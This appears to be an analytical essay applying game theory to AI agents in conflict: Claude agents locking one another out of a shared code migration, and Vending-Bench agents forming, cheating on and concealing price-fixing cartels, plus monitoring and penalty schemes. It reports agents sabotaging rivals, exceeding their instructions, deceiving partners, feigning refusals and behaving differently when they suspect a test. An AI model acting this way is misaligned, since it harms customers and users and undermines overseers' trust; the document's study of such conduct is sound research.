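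The prediction about giving up depends on numbers that nobody measured. If fighting subtracts 4 points from an agent's score, an agent that joins two fighters has a net loss of 1 point on average and does better to hold back, so in equilibrium two agents fight and one stays out. *Dynamic Escalation in Multiplayer Rivalries* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2018) describes another reason to stay out for a while. A contender that is behind may delay because it expects another rival to take on the leader, so an agent that seems to have given up may only be waiting.

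The contest describes the older models' behaviour much better than Mythos 5's. An agent that has locked out both rivals has won, and with these payoffs it would be worse off if it let them back in. Some Mythos 5 agents let them back in anyway. Either their choices favoured something besides the assigned language, or they expected the victory not to last, for instance because a human might overturn it.

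### A war of attrition

Delay may have mattered more than force. In a war of attrition, each player uses up resources for as long as it stays in, and the last one left wins the prize. Biologists first used these models to study conflicts between animals, and economists now apply them to firms in shrinking industries.

Take two agents that each value winning at *v* and pay *c* for every hour the dispute lasts. If an agent stays in for a short time *dt*, it pays *c dt*. It wins *v* if its rival quits in that time, which happens with probability λ*dt*. The agent is indifferent between staying and quitting when these are equal, so in the symmetric equilibrium each agent quits at the rate

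λ = *c*/*v*.

If *v* is 4 and *c* is 1, each agent quits at a rate of 0.25 per hour. The dispute then lasts two hours on average, and 14% of disputes are still going after four hours. Each agent has an even chance of winning 4 points and loses an average of 2 points during the dispute, so its expected gain is zero.

This model predicts long disputes that end when an agent gives up, which happens sooner if delay does more harm to the agents. A threat never to quit is not very credible, because every agent wants its rival to believe such a threat. Talk can still help the agents choose an equilibrium. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) describes equilibria in which one player leaves at once and the other would never leave, so neither wastes anything on fighting. If the agents could agree on who should stay, they would reach one of these equilibria.

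The equilibrium with gradual quitting is also odd because it favors the player that values the prize less. In Levin's example, one player values the prize at 5 and the other at 10, and the one that values it at 10 quits twice as fast and wins only a third of the time. This happens because each player's quitting rate has to keep the other indifferent between staying and quitting. If each player has a small chance of being a type that never quits, only one equilibrium remains, and in it the player that values the prize less may quit at the start.

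When three agents compete for one prize, the prediction depends on whether an agent that quits keeps incurring losses until the dispute ends. Klemperer and Bulow's *The Generalized War of Attrition* shows that if a player's losses stop when it leaves, all but two players leave immediately. If the losses continue until the dispute ends, each player's exit time doesn't depend on what the others do. Either version could describe the three Claude agents, because an agent that stops saves its effort, but its user still has an unstable program until the other two finish.

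The war of attrition model accounts for the passive endings, and for the deadlocks if the agents had almost nothing to lose by delaying. One Mythos Preview agent did see a downside to delay, writing that an endless fight could make the live system unusable. But it wrote this while considering whether to lock the others out, and players in a war of attrition can only stay or quit. The standard model also doesn't allow a truce in which all three stop, so it can't account for two of the four endings, the lockout and the truce.

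Even the deadlocks are ambiguous. If a run was still going after four hours, its agents might have been following their orders literally, like Levin's players that never quit, but they might equally have been agents that would have quit in the fifth hour. There are so many versions and equilibria that an analyst who already knows when the agents quit can nearly always find values of *c* and *v* to match.

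### Mistaken hostility

The agents may instead have fought because they misjudged one another. In a game of incomplete information, players don't know each other's payoffs and have to act on probabilities. Suppose an agent would rather negotiate than win by force, but does worst if it negotiates while a rival attacks:

| | Both rivals negotiate | At least one rival fights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent negotiates | 4 | 0 |
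| Agent fights | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the chance that at least one rival fights, negotiating yields 4(1 − *q*) on average and fighting yields 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, so fighting is better when *q* exceeds one third. With two rivals, *q* can pass that threshold even if the agent isn't very suspicious of either. If it gives each an independent 20% chance of fighting, *q* is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Baliga and Sjöström study how far such suspicion can spread. Suppose 5% of players always fight. Another 10% fight if they see at least a 5% chance of meeting a fighter, which brings the total to 15%. If the next 25% fight at a 15% chance, the total reaches 40%, and if everyone else fights at 40%, the whole population ends up fighting, although 95% would have preferred peace. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under some conditions, conflict is certain however rare the truly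 hostile players are.

In the same model, talk can reduce the chance of conflict almost to zero if hostile players are rare enough, even though nobody enforces what the players say. Every player has a reason to sound peaceful, because it wants its opponent to stand down. Moderately tough players still send a threatening message because they care most about matching the other's move, and the threat removes their doubt about what that move will be, though it makes a fight more likely. The rest send a peaceful message, so the messages carry some information.

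On this reading, agents should escalate while they are ignorant of one another's orders and calm down once they understand those orders. This fits Anthropic's successful runs, in which agents broke out of the conflict after recognising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They left written apologies, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. The reading can also explain the reversed lockouts, because an agent might shut others out in self-defence and then relent when it learned what they were doing.

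An earlier, accidental case, described in Anthropic's June 2026 safety assessment of Mythos 5, suggests the same conclusion. A fault placed some agents that were solving mathematics problems in the same workspace, and many shut one another down although their tasks did not conflict. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter on their reasoning was stopping them, not that they faced a hostile rival. The agents also shared a limited allowance of requests, which gave them some reason to compete.

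Other evidence fits less well. The Mythos Preview agent that considered a lockout worried about harming "real colleagues", so it was considering force without thinking the others were hostile. Mutual understanding also does not remove the conflict, since the agents still have one program and three languages. And because the agents decided for themselves whether to communicate, talking may not have caused the truces. A model inclined to compromise might both write more messages and settle more often.

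### A performance contest as a way out

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the program's performance in all three languages and keep the winner. In the run that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set.

All three might agree to this, given the numbers from the one-winner contest. A fight among all three is worth 2 points to each agent. A performance test that an agent wins with probability *p* is worth 9*p*, so the agent should accept if *p* is at least 2/9, or about 22%. If the agents have equal chances, *p* is 1/3 and all three should accept.

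The test replaced the agents' fight over the program with a milder dispute over how to measure it. The Rust agent can do better by proposing a measure that favours Rust, as long as each rival still thinks it has at least a 22% chance. If the rivals judge their chances correctly, this leaves the Rust agent with up to 56%, worth 5 points. If they overrate their chances, it can get more. But the rivals would lower their estimates, and might refuse, if the measure looked chosen to suit Rust. The agent showed this concern in its reasoning, where it expected Rust to win, called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself not to appear to be "metric shopping".

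Anthropic calls the agreement a commitment device, an arrangement by which players limit their own later choices. It had no outside enforcer, unlike the contracts in *CoopEval*, where software made the payments. Under the payoffs of the one-winner contest, a loser would do better to resume the fight. In a war of attrition, though, the result can hold without an enforcer. If everyone expects the winner to stay and the losers to leave, a loser that stays only makes itself worse off by prolonging the dispute. The losers gave way, which is evidence against the one-winner contest. But they may just have been keeping their word, which the shop-running agents in the next section often failed to do.

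### Whose payoffs?

These payoffs belong to the agents, and their users might rank the outcomes differently. If the Rust agent wins by locking the others out, one user gets the language they asked for and two don't. The same is true if it wins a performance test, but Anthropic counts that run as a truce. If all three agents stop and call a human, which is also a truce, nobody has a finished program yet, but the users can still decide. A truce rate of 98% therefore doesn't measure how many users got what they wanted.

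*The Agents Called a Truce* concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents' deal dropped two of the three users' requests. However, two users would have been disappointed whatever the agents did. A better complaint is that the agents chose the program's language when their instructions were only to carry out a migration. The users might have cared less about performance than about which language their staff could maintain. If all three users worked for one company, the natural payoffs would be the company's, including the damage done before the truce.

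Anderson sees a difficult trade-off in training. Agents that pursue an assigned goal too eagerly may start fights like these, while agents that readily defer to a group may abandon their own task for the group's. A payoff table that rewards only peace would hide the abandoned tasks, and one that rewards only finishing the assigned task would make the fighting look rational.

### An experiment to separate the readings

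The original experiment let the agents find out about one another in their own way, so a better test would have the researchers control that information. In one condition, each agent would receive an accurate notice of the other two agents and their orders. In another, all three would receive the same order, such as moving the program to Rust, but no notice, so they would still get in one another's way by accident. Their prompt would have to state that the task counts as done no matter which agent finishes it. A third condition would keep the contradictory orders and double a stated hourly cost of staying in the dispute.

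| Change | One-winner contest | War of attrition | Mistaken hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the others' contradictory orders | As much force as before | Agents quit at the same rate | Much less force |
| Give all three the same order, without notice | No reason to fight | No reason to fight | Fights continue |
| Double the hourly cost | Little change if lockouts are quick | Agents quit twice as fast | Little change |

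The researchers should write down the payoffs and predictions before the runs begin, and record every lockout and when each agent quits. If they recorded only the endings, a run in which an agent reversed a lockout would again be counted only as a truce. With 120 runs per condition, a fall in the share of runs with a lockout from 50% to 30% would be more than three standard errors, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The results might also differ between models. For example, Opus 4.6 could keep fighting after reading the notice, while Mythos 5 could stop.

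## Rival shops that make and break price agreements

Agents that run rival shops have been less reliable at keeping agreements than the agents that lost the performance test, which honoured theirs. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, language models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email one another. During 2026, several models agreed to fix prices, and some then undercut their partners.

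### Five months of cartels

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version. A model starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Its prompt defines success solely as its bank balance after one year. In the Arena, all the vending machines stand at the same location. The agents may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

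The table shows what happened to price agreements in four Arena tests.

| Test | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June, 5 games | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 made every proposal; Opus 4.8 accepted proposals; GPT-5.5 never did |
| July, 6 games | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game |
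| September, 4 games | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

These results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (all 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in an earlier Arena test, as Futurism reported.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs also compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. The share of its emails that dealt with coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the gap.

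In the July test, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Without the number of agreements each model made, these counts don't show which was the least reliable partner. For example, a model that broke 11 of 20 agreements would have kept a larger share than one that made only two and broke both.

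### A floor of $2.15

One agreement from July shows the incentive to undercut. All three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Reece (2026), the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but told Sol it wouldn't report the move, because it considered it competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to the agents' management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management sent its usual automatic reply and did nothing.

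To see how much an agent could gain by undercutting the others by one cent, suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split equally between machines with the same price. This is close to the Arena, where Andon Labs says customers almost always choose the cheapest option. At $2.15, each agent sells ten bottles at a profit of $0.65 each and earns $6.50 a day. If one agent lowers its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 and earns $19.20, while the others earn nothing.

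### When cheap talk helps

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not directly lower the sender's payoff or commit anyone to an action. Such a message can still change the outcome if the sender has no reason to lie. In the stag hunt described earlier, a hunter who plans to catch a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt the stag. If the other hunter believes the promise, the sender does best to keep it. Talk can therefore lead both hunters to the better equilibrium.

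A one-day price pact gives an agent a reason to mislead its rivals about its price. An agent that plans to charge $2.14 gains most if its rivals believe it will charge $2.15. An honest seller and a cheat would both send an email promising $2.15, so rivals can't tell from the email which of them wrote it.

Talk becomes more useful when the sellers compete every day. Patient sellers may be able to sustain many different prices, and an email that names $2.15 can spare them weeks of trial and error. The email solves the problem of equilibrium selection, but the sellers will keep to that price only if they fear losing future profit.

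In its August study, Anthropic compared how agents set prices with and without a private channel for talking to each other. Three to eight sellers had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With the private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too.

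The result with the private channel is more convincing. Sellers with identical costs also charge identical prices when they compete hard, and copies of one model may choose the same number without any understanding between them. The matched prices indicate collusion only if they were well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how high they were. As the experiments with two sellers showed, when sellers charge high prices without communicating, it is also necessary to test how they respond to a price cut.

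The size of the group should matter as well. If *n* sellers of identical products share a monopoly profit *M* equally, each gets *M*/*n* per round. Undercutting by a cent brings in almost all of *M* once, and nothing afterwards if the others respond with a permanent price war. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile when

(*M*/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *M*, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For a price agreement to hold, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight. A promise among eight agents is therefore less reliable than the same promise among three, even if all are equally honest.

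### Why the promises break

All the agents in the Arena know when the year ends, so by backward induction a price floor should fail from the first day. Sol broke the floor at once, but it is unlikely to have done so because of backward induction, since none of the models Pal and colleagues tested defected before the last round of a ten-round game.

The rivals' response matters more. Suppose they notice the price cut after one day and start a price war that leaves every agent selling at $1.51 and making a profit of $0.10 a day. With three days left, an honest agent earns $19.50 and a cheat earns $19.40, so cheating is more profitable only in the last two days. If the rivals take a week to respond, cheating is more profitable whenever 20 or fewer days remain.

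Opus 5's actual response was much milder: it matched the price of $2.14, only one cent below the floor. If all three agents sell at that price, each earns $6.40 a day instead of $6.50. Sol would have gained $12.70 on the first day and lost $0.10 on each later day. Those losses would have taken 127 days to cancel the gain, so undercutting the floor could attract even a patient agent.

Slow detection probably affected another agreement. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned a pact with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi. The agents could have checked competitors' prices more often, but a seller that trusts a promise has less reason to check.

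Agents that want a price agreement to last can back it with a threat. Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war. In one email it warned that it and a partner had deeper reserves than a third seller, which would run out of money first. The threat is believable if the survivors expect to recover their losses once the weaker seller is gone. In at least one case, Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly".

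A shop that supplies its rivals can also enforce a price agreement without a court. Opus 5 set up a wholesale business without being asked and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 planned a similar arrangement, in which a competitor would come to depend on it for stock. A wholesaler can stop deliveries to a shop that breaks the agreed price, which gives the shop a reason to keep its promise.

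### Earning more, or earning more than the others

The analysis so far assumes that each agent wants as much money as possible. But TechRepublic describes the July mission as making more money than the other models, a goal that can produce a different game.

The table uses the same 30 customers and the same cost of $1.50. Firm A's lead is its profit minus its rivals' average profit.

| Situation | A's daily profit | A's lead |
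|---|---|---|
| Two firms, both charge $1.60 | $1.50 | 0 |
| Two firms, both charge $2.15 | $9.75 | 0 |
| Two firms, only A cuts to $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |
| Three firms, all charge $1.60 | $1.00 | 0 |
| Three firms, all charge $2.15 | $6.50 | 0 |
| Three firms, A and B cut to $2.14 | $9.60 | $4.80 |

With two firms, A's lead is B's deficit, so their leads always add up to zero, which makes this a constant-sum game. Raising both prices from $1.60 to $2.15 multiplies each firm's profit by more than six but leaves both leads at zero, so a firm that cares only about its lead has no reason to want the agreement. The threat of a price war can't sustain the agreement either, because the lead is also zero in a price war.

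With three firms, the leads still add up to zero, but two firms can gain at the expense of the third. If A and B charge $2.14 while C stays at $2.15, A and B each lead by $4.80 and C trails by $9.60. The gain lasts only until C notices and matches the price, and in the meantime A and B are each tempted to undercut the other. Kimi K3 was in a similar position during the week it faced two cheaper rivals, although the reports don't establish that those rivals had coordinated.

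Sol's behaviour fits either goal. It gained a day of high sales if its goal was to make money, and if its goal was to win, a general price floor was useless except as bait. It is harder to explain why the rivals accepted if their only goal was to win, unless they also planned to cheat. Andon Labs could test this by running the same game twice and changing only the sentence that states the goal.

The June test also suggests that proposing cartels is not a reliable way to win. Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to join a cartel. A seller outside a cartel can profit by slightly undercutting its members, but GPT-5.5 may simply have been better at the rest of the business.

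### The same incentives, different models

Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because models responded to similar incentives in opposite ways. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games. Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in four games and never took part. It had different rivals, but an agent can reject a cartel whoever its rivals are. When each ran a machine alone, Opus 5.5 earned $9,235 and Opus 5 earned $11,182, so refusing to collude can't explain all of Opus 5.5's lower profits.

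Training is the most likely source of such differences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it dropped the training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found no sign in Opus 4.8 of the lies and power-seeking it had seen in recent Claude models.

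Price-fixing became rarer but did not disappear. The change also made the model worse at running a shop. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so a firmer test would train two versions of one model, with and without the business training, and put both in the Arena.

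Agents can refuse to collude for different reasons, and game theory helps to tell these apart when a record of the refusals alone would not. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude, saying it was "risky and probably against the rules", while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appealed to ethics and integrity. If these reasons are genuine, Opus 4.8 should become more willing to collude after learning that management never acts, but Sonnet 4.5 should not.

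A written refusal to fix prices may not lead to lower prices. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which Fable 5 formally rejected an invitation to fix prices while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An auditor who searched the emails for agreements would miss this case. In another run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

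### Knowing that the shop is not real

That remark about a simulation suggests another explanation, that an agent may give no weight to its customers' losses if it believes the customers don't exist. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Awareness of being in a simulation can also make an agent more careful, and Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishments the designers had programmed.

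Newer models can recognise this test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper about the benchmark, including how the benchmark calculates demand. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed only small orders and missed wholesale discounts, so its suspicion may have reduced its profit.

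*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, compares lying to a supplier here with lying to another player in the board game Diplomacy. On that view, playing to win is reasonable, and unusually honest play might be an attempt to please a grader. This argument makes behaviour in the Arena weaker evidence of behaviour in real shops, and it applies equally to the cartels and to Opus 5.5's good behaviour.

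When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being tested, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. Applying the same method to agents in the Arena would show how much of their price-fixing depends on internally representing the Arena as a simulation.

Other tests don't settle the matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates Claude Opus 5 as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit, yet the model joined a cartel in every Arena game. The audit and the Arena put the model in different situations, so both results can be accurate. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established that models distinguish benchmarks from reality as reliably as people distinguish video games from real life.

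### From the Arena to real markets

The Arena shows that some models will propose a cartel without being told to, negotiate its terms in plain language, and go ahead after noting that it may be illegal. A company that lets a pricing agent email competitors should take that possibility seriously. How often this happened in the Arena is a much weaker guide to real markets, where a cartel risks prosecution, its emails can become evidence, and many customers don't switch shops to save a cent.

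The number of broken agreements is also a poor measure of competition. After Sol broke its promise and Opus 5 matched its price, a customer could buy a drink for $2.14 instead of $2.15. How far prices stayed above cost after each agreement and each breach would be a more informative measure for customers.

Andon Labs has since given agents real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI models devise and run their own online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had made more than $15,000 on average in the simulated vending business. The agents sold different products and weren't set up as direct rivals, so the test provides no evidence about whether they would fix prices with real money.

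## When a group of agents can be trusted: penalties, audits and guarantees

Someone who uses several agents can't read every email they send or check every price they set. Trusting them means relying on them without checking every action. How sensible that is depends on how much work checking takes and how much an agent could gain by misbehaving between checks.

### Trust as checking less

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, treat trust as a strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Checking what the other player did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25. A tit-for-tat player has to check every round to know which move to copy. A trusting player starts the same way, but once the other player's cooperative moves outnumber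 its defections by three, it cooperates regardless and checks each round with a probability of only 25%. If a check uncovers a defection, it goes back to tit for tat.

The danger is that a partner will cooperate for three rounds and then defect for good. The table uses these payoffs and a 50-round game. A partner that stayed honest after winning trust would earn 47 in the remaining rounds, not counting its own checking costs.

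| Chance of a check in each round | Truster's total with an honest partner | Partner's earnings if it defects once trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5 | 2 |
| 25% | 46.3 | 8 |
| 10% | 48.1 | 20 |
| 2% | 49.0 | 61 |

The truster gets most of the saving from the first reduction in checking. Reducing it further, from 10% to 2%, saves less than one additional point and makes betrayal profitable.

Han and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied those who did well. Trust was the most common strategy as long as each check reduced the checker's payoff by no more than about 0.3. Above that, players who always defected took over. Trust did better in long relationships. In short ones of about 20 rounds with very high stakes, players who defected after gaining trust took over. A lone truster does worse than the defectors around it, so trust can't easily return. Trust can also reduce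 cooperation when checks lower payoffs only slightly but trusters rarely make them, because plain tit for tat would have kept out the players who betray trust.

An owner can therefore reasonably check an agent less after a good record, but should keep some checks and make them unpredictable. A good record is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that will betray later produces the same record. The model assumes that betrayers know exactly when trust begins, which overstates the risk, and that every check reveals the truth, which understates it.

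### When a check reveals nothing

Users may examine a result closely and still miss a loss if they have nothing to compare it with. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and gave a short interview about what to trade and how to bargain. The agents then negotiated in a chat channel with no further human input. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

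Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run determined who got what. In that run and one other, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

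The employees rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 favours neither side. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the survey is too small to establish whether people noticed a difference. They also ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone might sensibly prefer the run where they got a better item at a worse price.

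Haiku's users lost money without anyone having to cheat, so a search for misconduct would have found nothing. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Anthropic could measure the loss because the same items sold in several runs. An owner could make a similar comparison by having a different agent negotiate the same deal in a simulation.

### A penalty that outweighs the gain

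Where checks do reveal cheating, a penalty can make up for checking rarely. Suppose an agent gains *g* by cheating, an auditor catches it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *S*. Cheating then yields *g* − *pS* on average, compared with 0 for honesty, so the penalty deters cheating when

*pS* ≥ *g*.

In the two-firm pricing market, a seller earns 0.115 more per period at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. If the auditor catches one offence in ten, the penalty has to be at least 1.15 to cancel that gain, which is more than three periods' profit. If the law caps the penalty at one period's profit of 0.338, the auditor has to catch at least 34% of offences.

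Auditors also make mistakes. If they penalise an honest agent with probability *f*, an honest agent loses *fS* on average, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ *g*. An auditor that flags honest and dishonest sellers equally often does not deter dishonesty, no matter how large the fine is.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule for collusion, but it uses the chance of detection over a whole monitoring window and the gain from only one round. If the window covers five rounds, the penalty has to outweigh five rounds of gain. The rule also assumes that the penalty affects the agent's choices, but a fine on the agent's owner may not.

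### Fines for sellers that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the rule on language models that run two competing firms. Both firms make the same two products and choose how much of each to sell. The price of each product falls as the total quantity sold rises. The firms can collude without communicating if each concentrates on a different product.

The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the agents maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, ordinary code checked the public quantities for signs of collusion, such as specialisation and concentration. A flagged firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, and, as a last resort, a suspension. Two rounds of improvement earned a credit towards a lower fine. Every round, each agent's prompt included its current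 status and how to recover.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe division). The table shows the average score over 15 runs for each pair of sellers.

| Sellers | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
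| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All 90 runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe division occurred in 50% of runs with no rule, 44% with the prohibition and 6% with enforcement. The prohibition may have reduced collusion between the two Grok sellers, but the GPT-5 Mini sellers colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement lowered the score for every pair.

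The size of the fines helps explain why. In the market that this experiment copies, each firm earns about 1,444 per round in the Nash equilibrium and 1,800 if the two divide the products perfectly, a gain of about 356. A fine of 35% of those earnings is 630, which cancels the gain on average if firms that divide the market are fined at least 57% of the time. With a fine of 100%, 20% of the time is enough.

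But deterrence can't be the whole explanation, because fully deterred sellers would never have been fined. The software issued 427 fines over the 90 runs, and only nine runs had no warning or penalty. The agents often seem to have divided the market, been fined and then changed their behaviour. The notices may also have contributed, because each agent learned from them every round whether its behaviour was under review, whereas the prohibition never changed. A condition with notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

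The score also misses firms that keep prices high without dividing the market. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. The price is then 70, the same as under perfect division and above the equilibrium price of about 63, and each firm earns 1,500. Neither firm specialises and neither product is concentrated, so the score is 0. The monitoring software might flag the firms for choosing such similar quantities, but the published measure of success would count this as competition. Total profits were 16% lower with enforcement than with no rule, but that drop includes the fines, so it doesn't establish that customers paid less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

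### Warnings, damages and another competitor

Garra tested other remedies in the two-firm pricing market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers and the cautious prompt that had led to high prices. The collusion index here is based on prices, not profits.

| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
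| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning mentioned a regulator and possible penalties. It appears to have worked better than the written prohibition in the quantity experiment, perhaps because penalties, unlike a bare prohibition, would reduce profit. The model and the market also differed between the two experiments, and seven runs are too few to settle the matter.

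The software imposed damages by subtracting a penalty from each seller's profit in each period. The penalty was the chance of detection times the seller's accumulated overcharge, and both grew when prices stayed high. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator. Garra took the idea for these damages from the economist Joseph Harrington, whose model of cartels implies that fixed fines don't lower the price a cartel eventually charges. If the fine is the same for a small overcharge as for a large one, the cartel may as well charge more. Damages that grow with the overcharge remove that incentive.

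At a steady monopoly price, Garra's penalty is about 16 per period, more than the 11.5 a seller gains by charging that price, so the audit rule removes the incentive to charge it. But if two sellers both charged 1.65, each would still keep about 26.9 after the penalty, compared with 22.3 under competition. The agents settled well below 1.65 and missed this opportunity, but a more capable pair might find it.

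Adding a third seller lowered prices the most. This seller charged random prices near the old competitive level, which took customers from both agents. The collusion index accounts for the third seller by using a lower competitive price of 1.39. A regulator can't easily copy this remedy, because someone would have to run a real business that sells at those prices.

### What a certificate can cover

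A certificate for a group of agents could make at least three different claims.

| Claim | Main assumptions | A way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No agent gains by changing its strategy alone | The payoffs are right and the search for better strategies was thorough | The stable outcome harms people outside the game |
| The agent's past choices show low regret | The auditor knows the seller's costs, and rivals' choices stay fixed in the comparison | The seller passes by appearing to have higher costs |
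| The agent responded acceptably in off-path tests | The tests resemble deployment, and the agent doesn't treat them differently | A situation outside the tests provokes another response |

Two patient sellers that keep their prices at the monopoly level by threatening punishment can earn the equilibrium certificate. In the two-firm market, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the firms' combined profit by 0.23 per potential customer and costs each potential customer about 0.39. The certificate doesn't count the customers' loss because customers aren't players in the pricing game, so certifiers need a separate measure of the effect on outsiders.

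If an agent passes 300 randomly chosen off-path tests, such as forced price cuts, a certifier can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of such situations. That holds only for situations chosen in the same way. Nobody can test them all, because two sellers with 15 possible prices each can produce about 10²³⁵ different histories over 100 periods. Failures in a small range of situations can also matter. One of Tran and Yu's trained sellers matched a 10% price cut in full, but a rival could still profit from cuts of up to 5%.

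### Auditing a seller's regret

The regret certificate has the most developed method. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators audit a seller's data without inspecting its software. The seller draws each price at random from a probability distribution and records the distribution, the price and the sales. From these records, the auditor estimates the seller's swap regret (called calibrated regret in the paper), which is how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one. With high probability, a seller should pass if its regret is below a threshold and fail if its regret is at least twice that threshold.

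Sellers in a cartel pass up profitable price cuts, so their regret is high. The audit covers only the recorded periods, so an agent that passes may still collude later.

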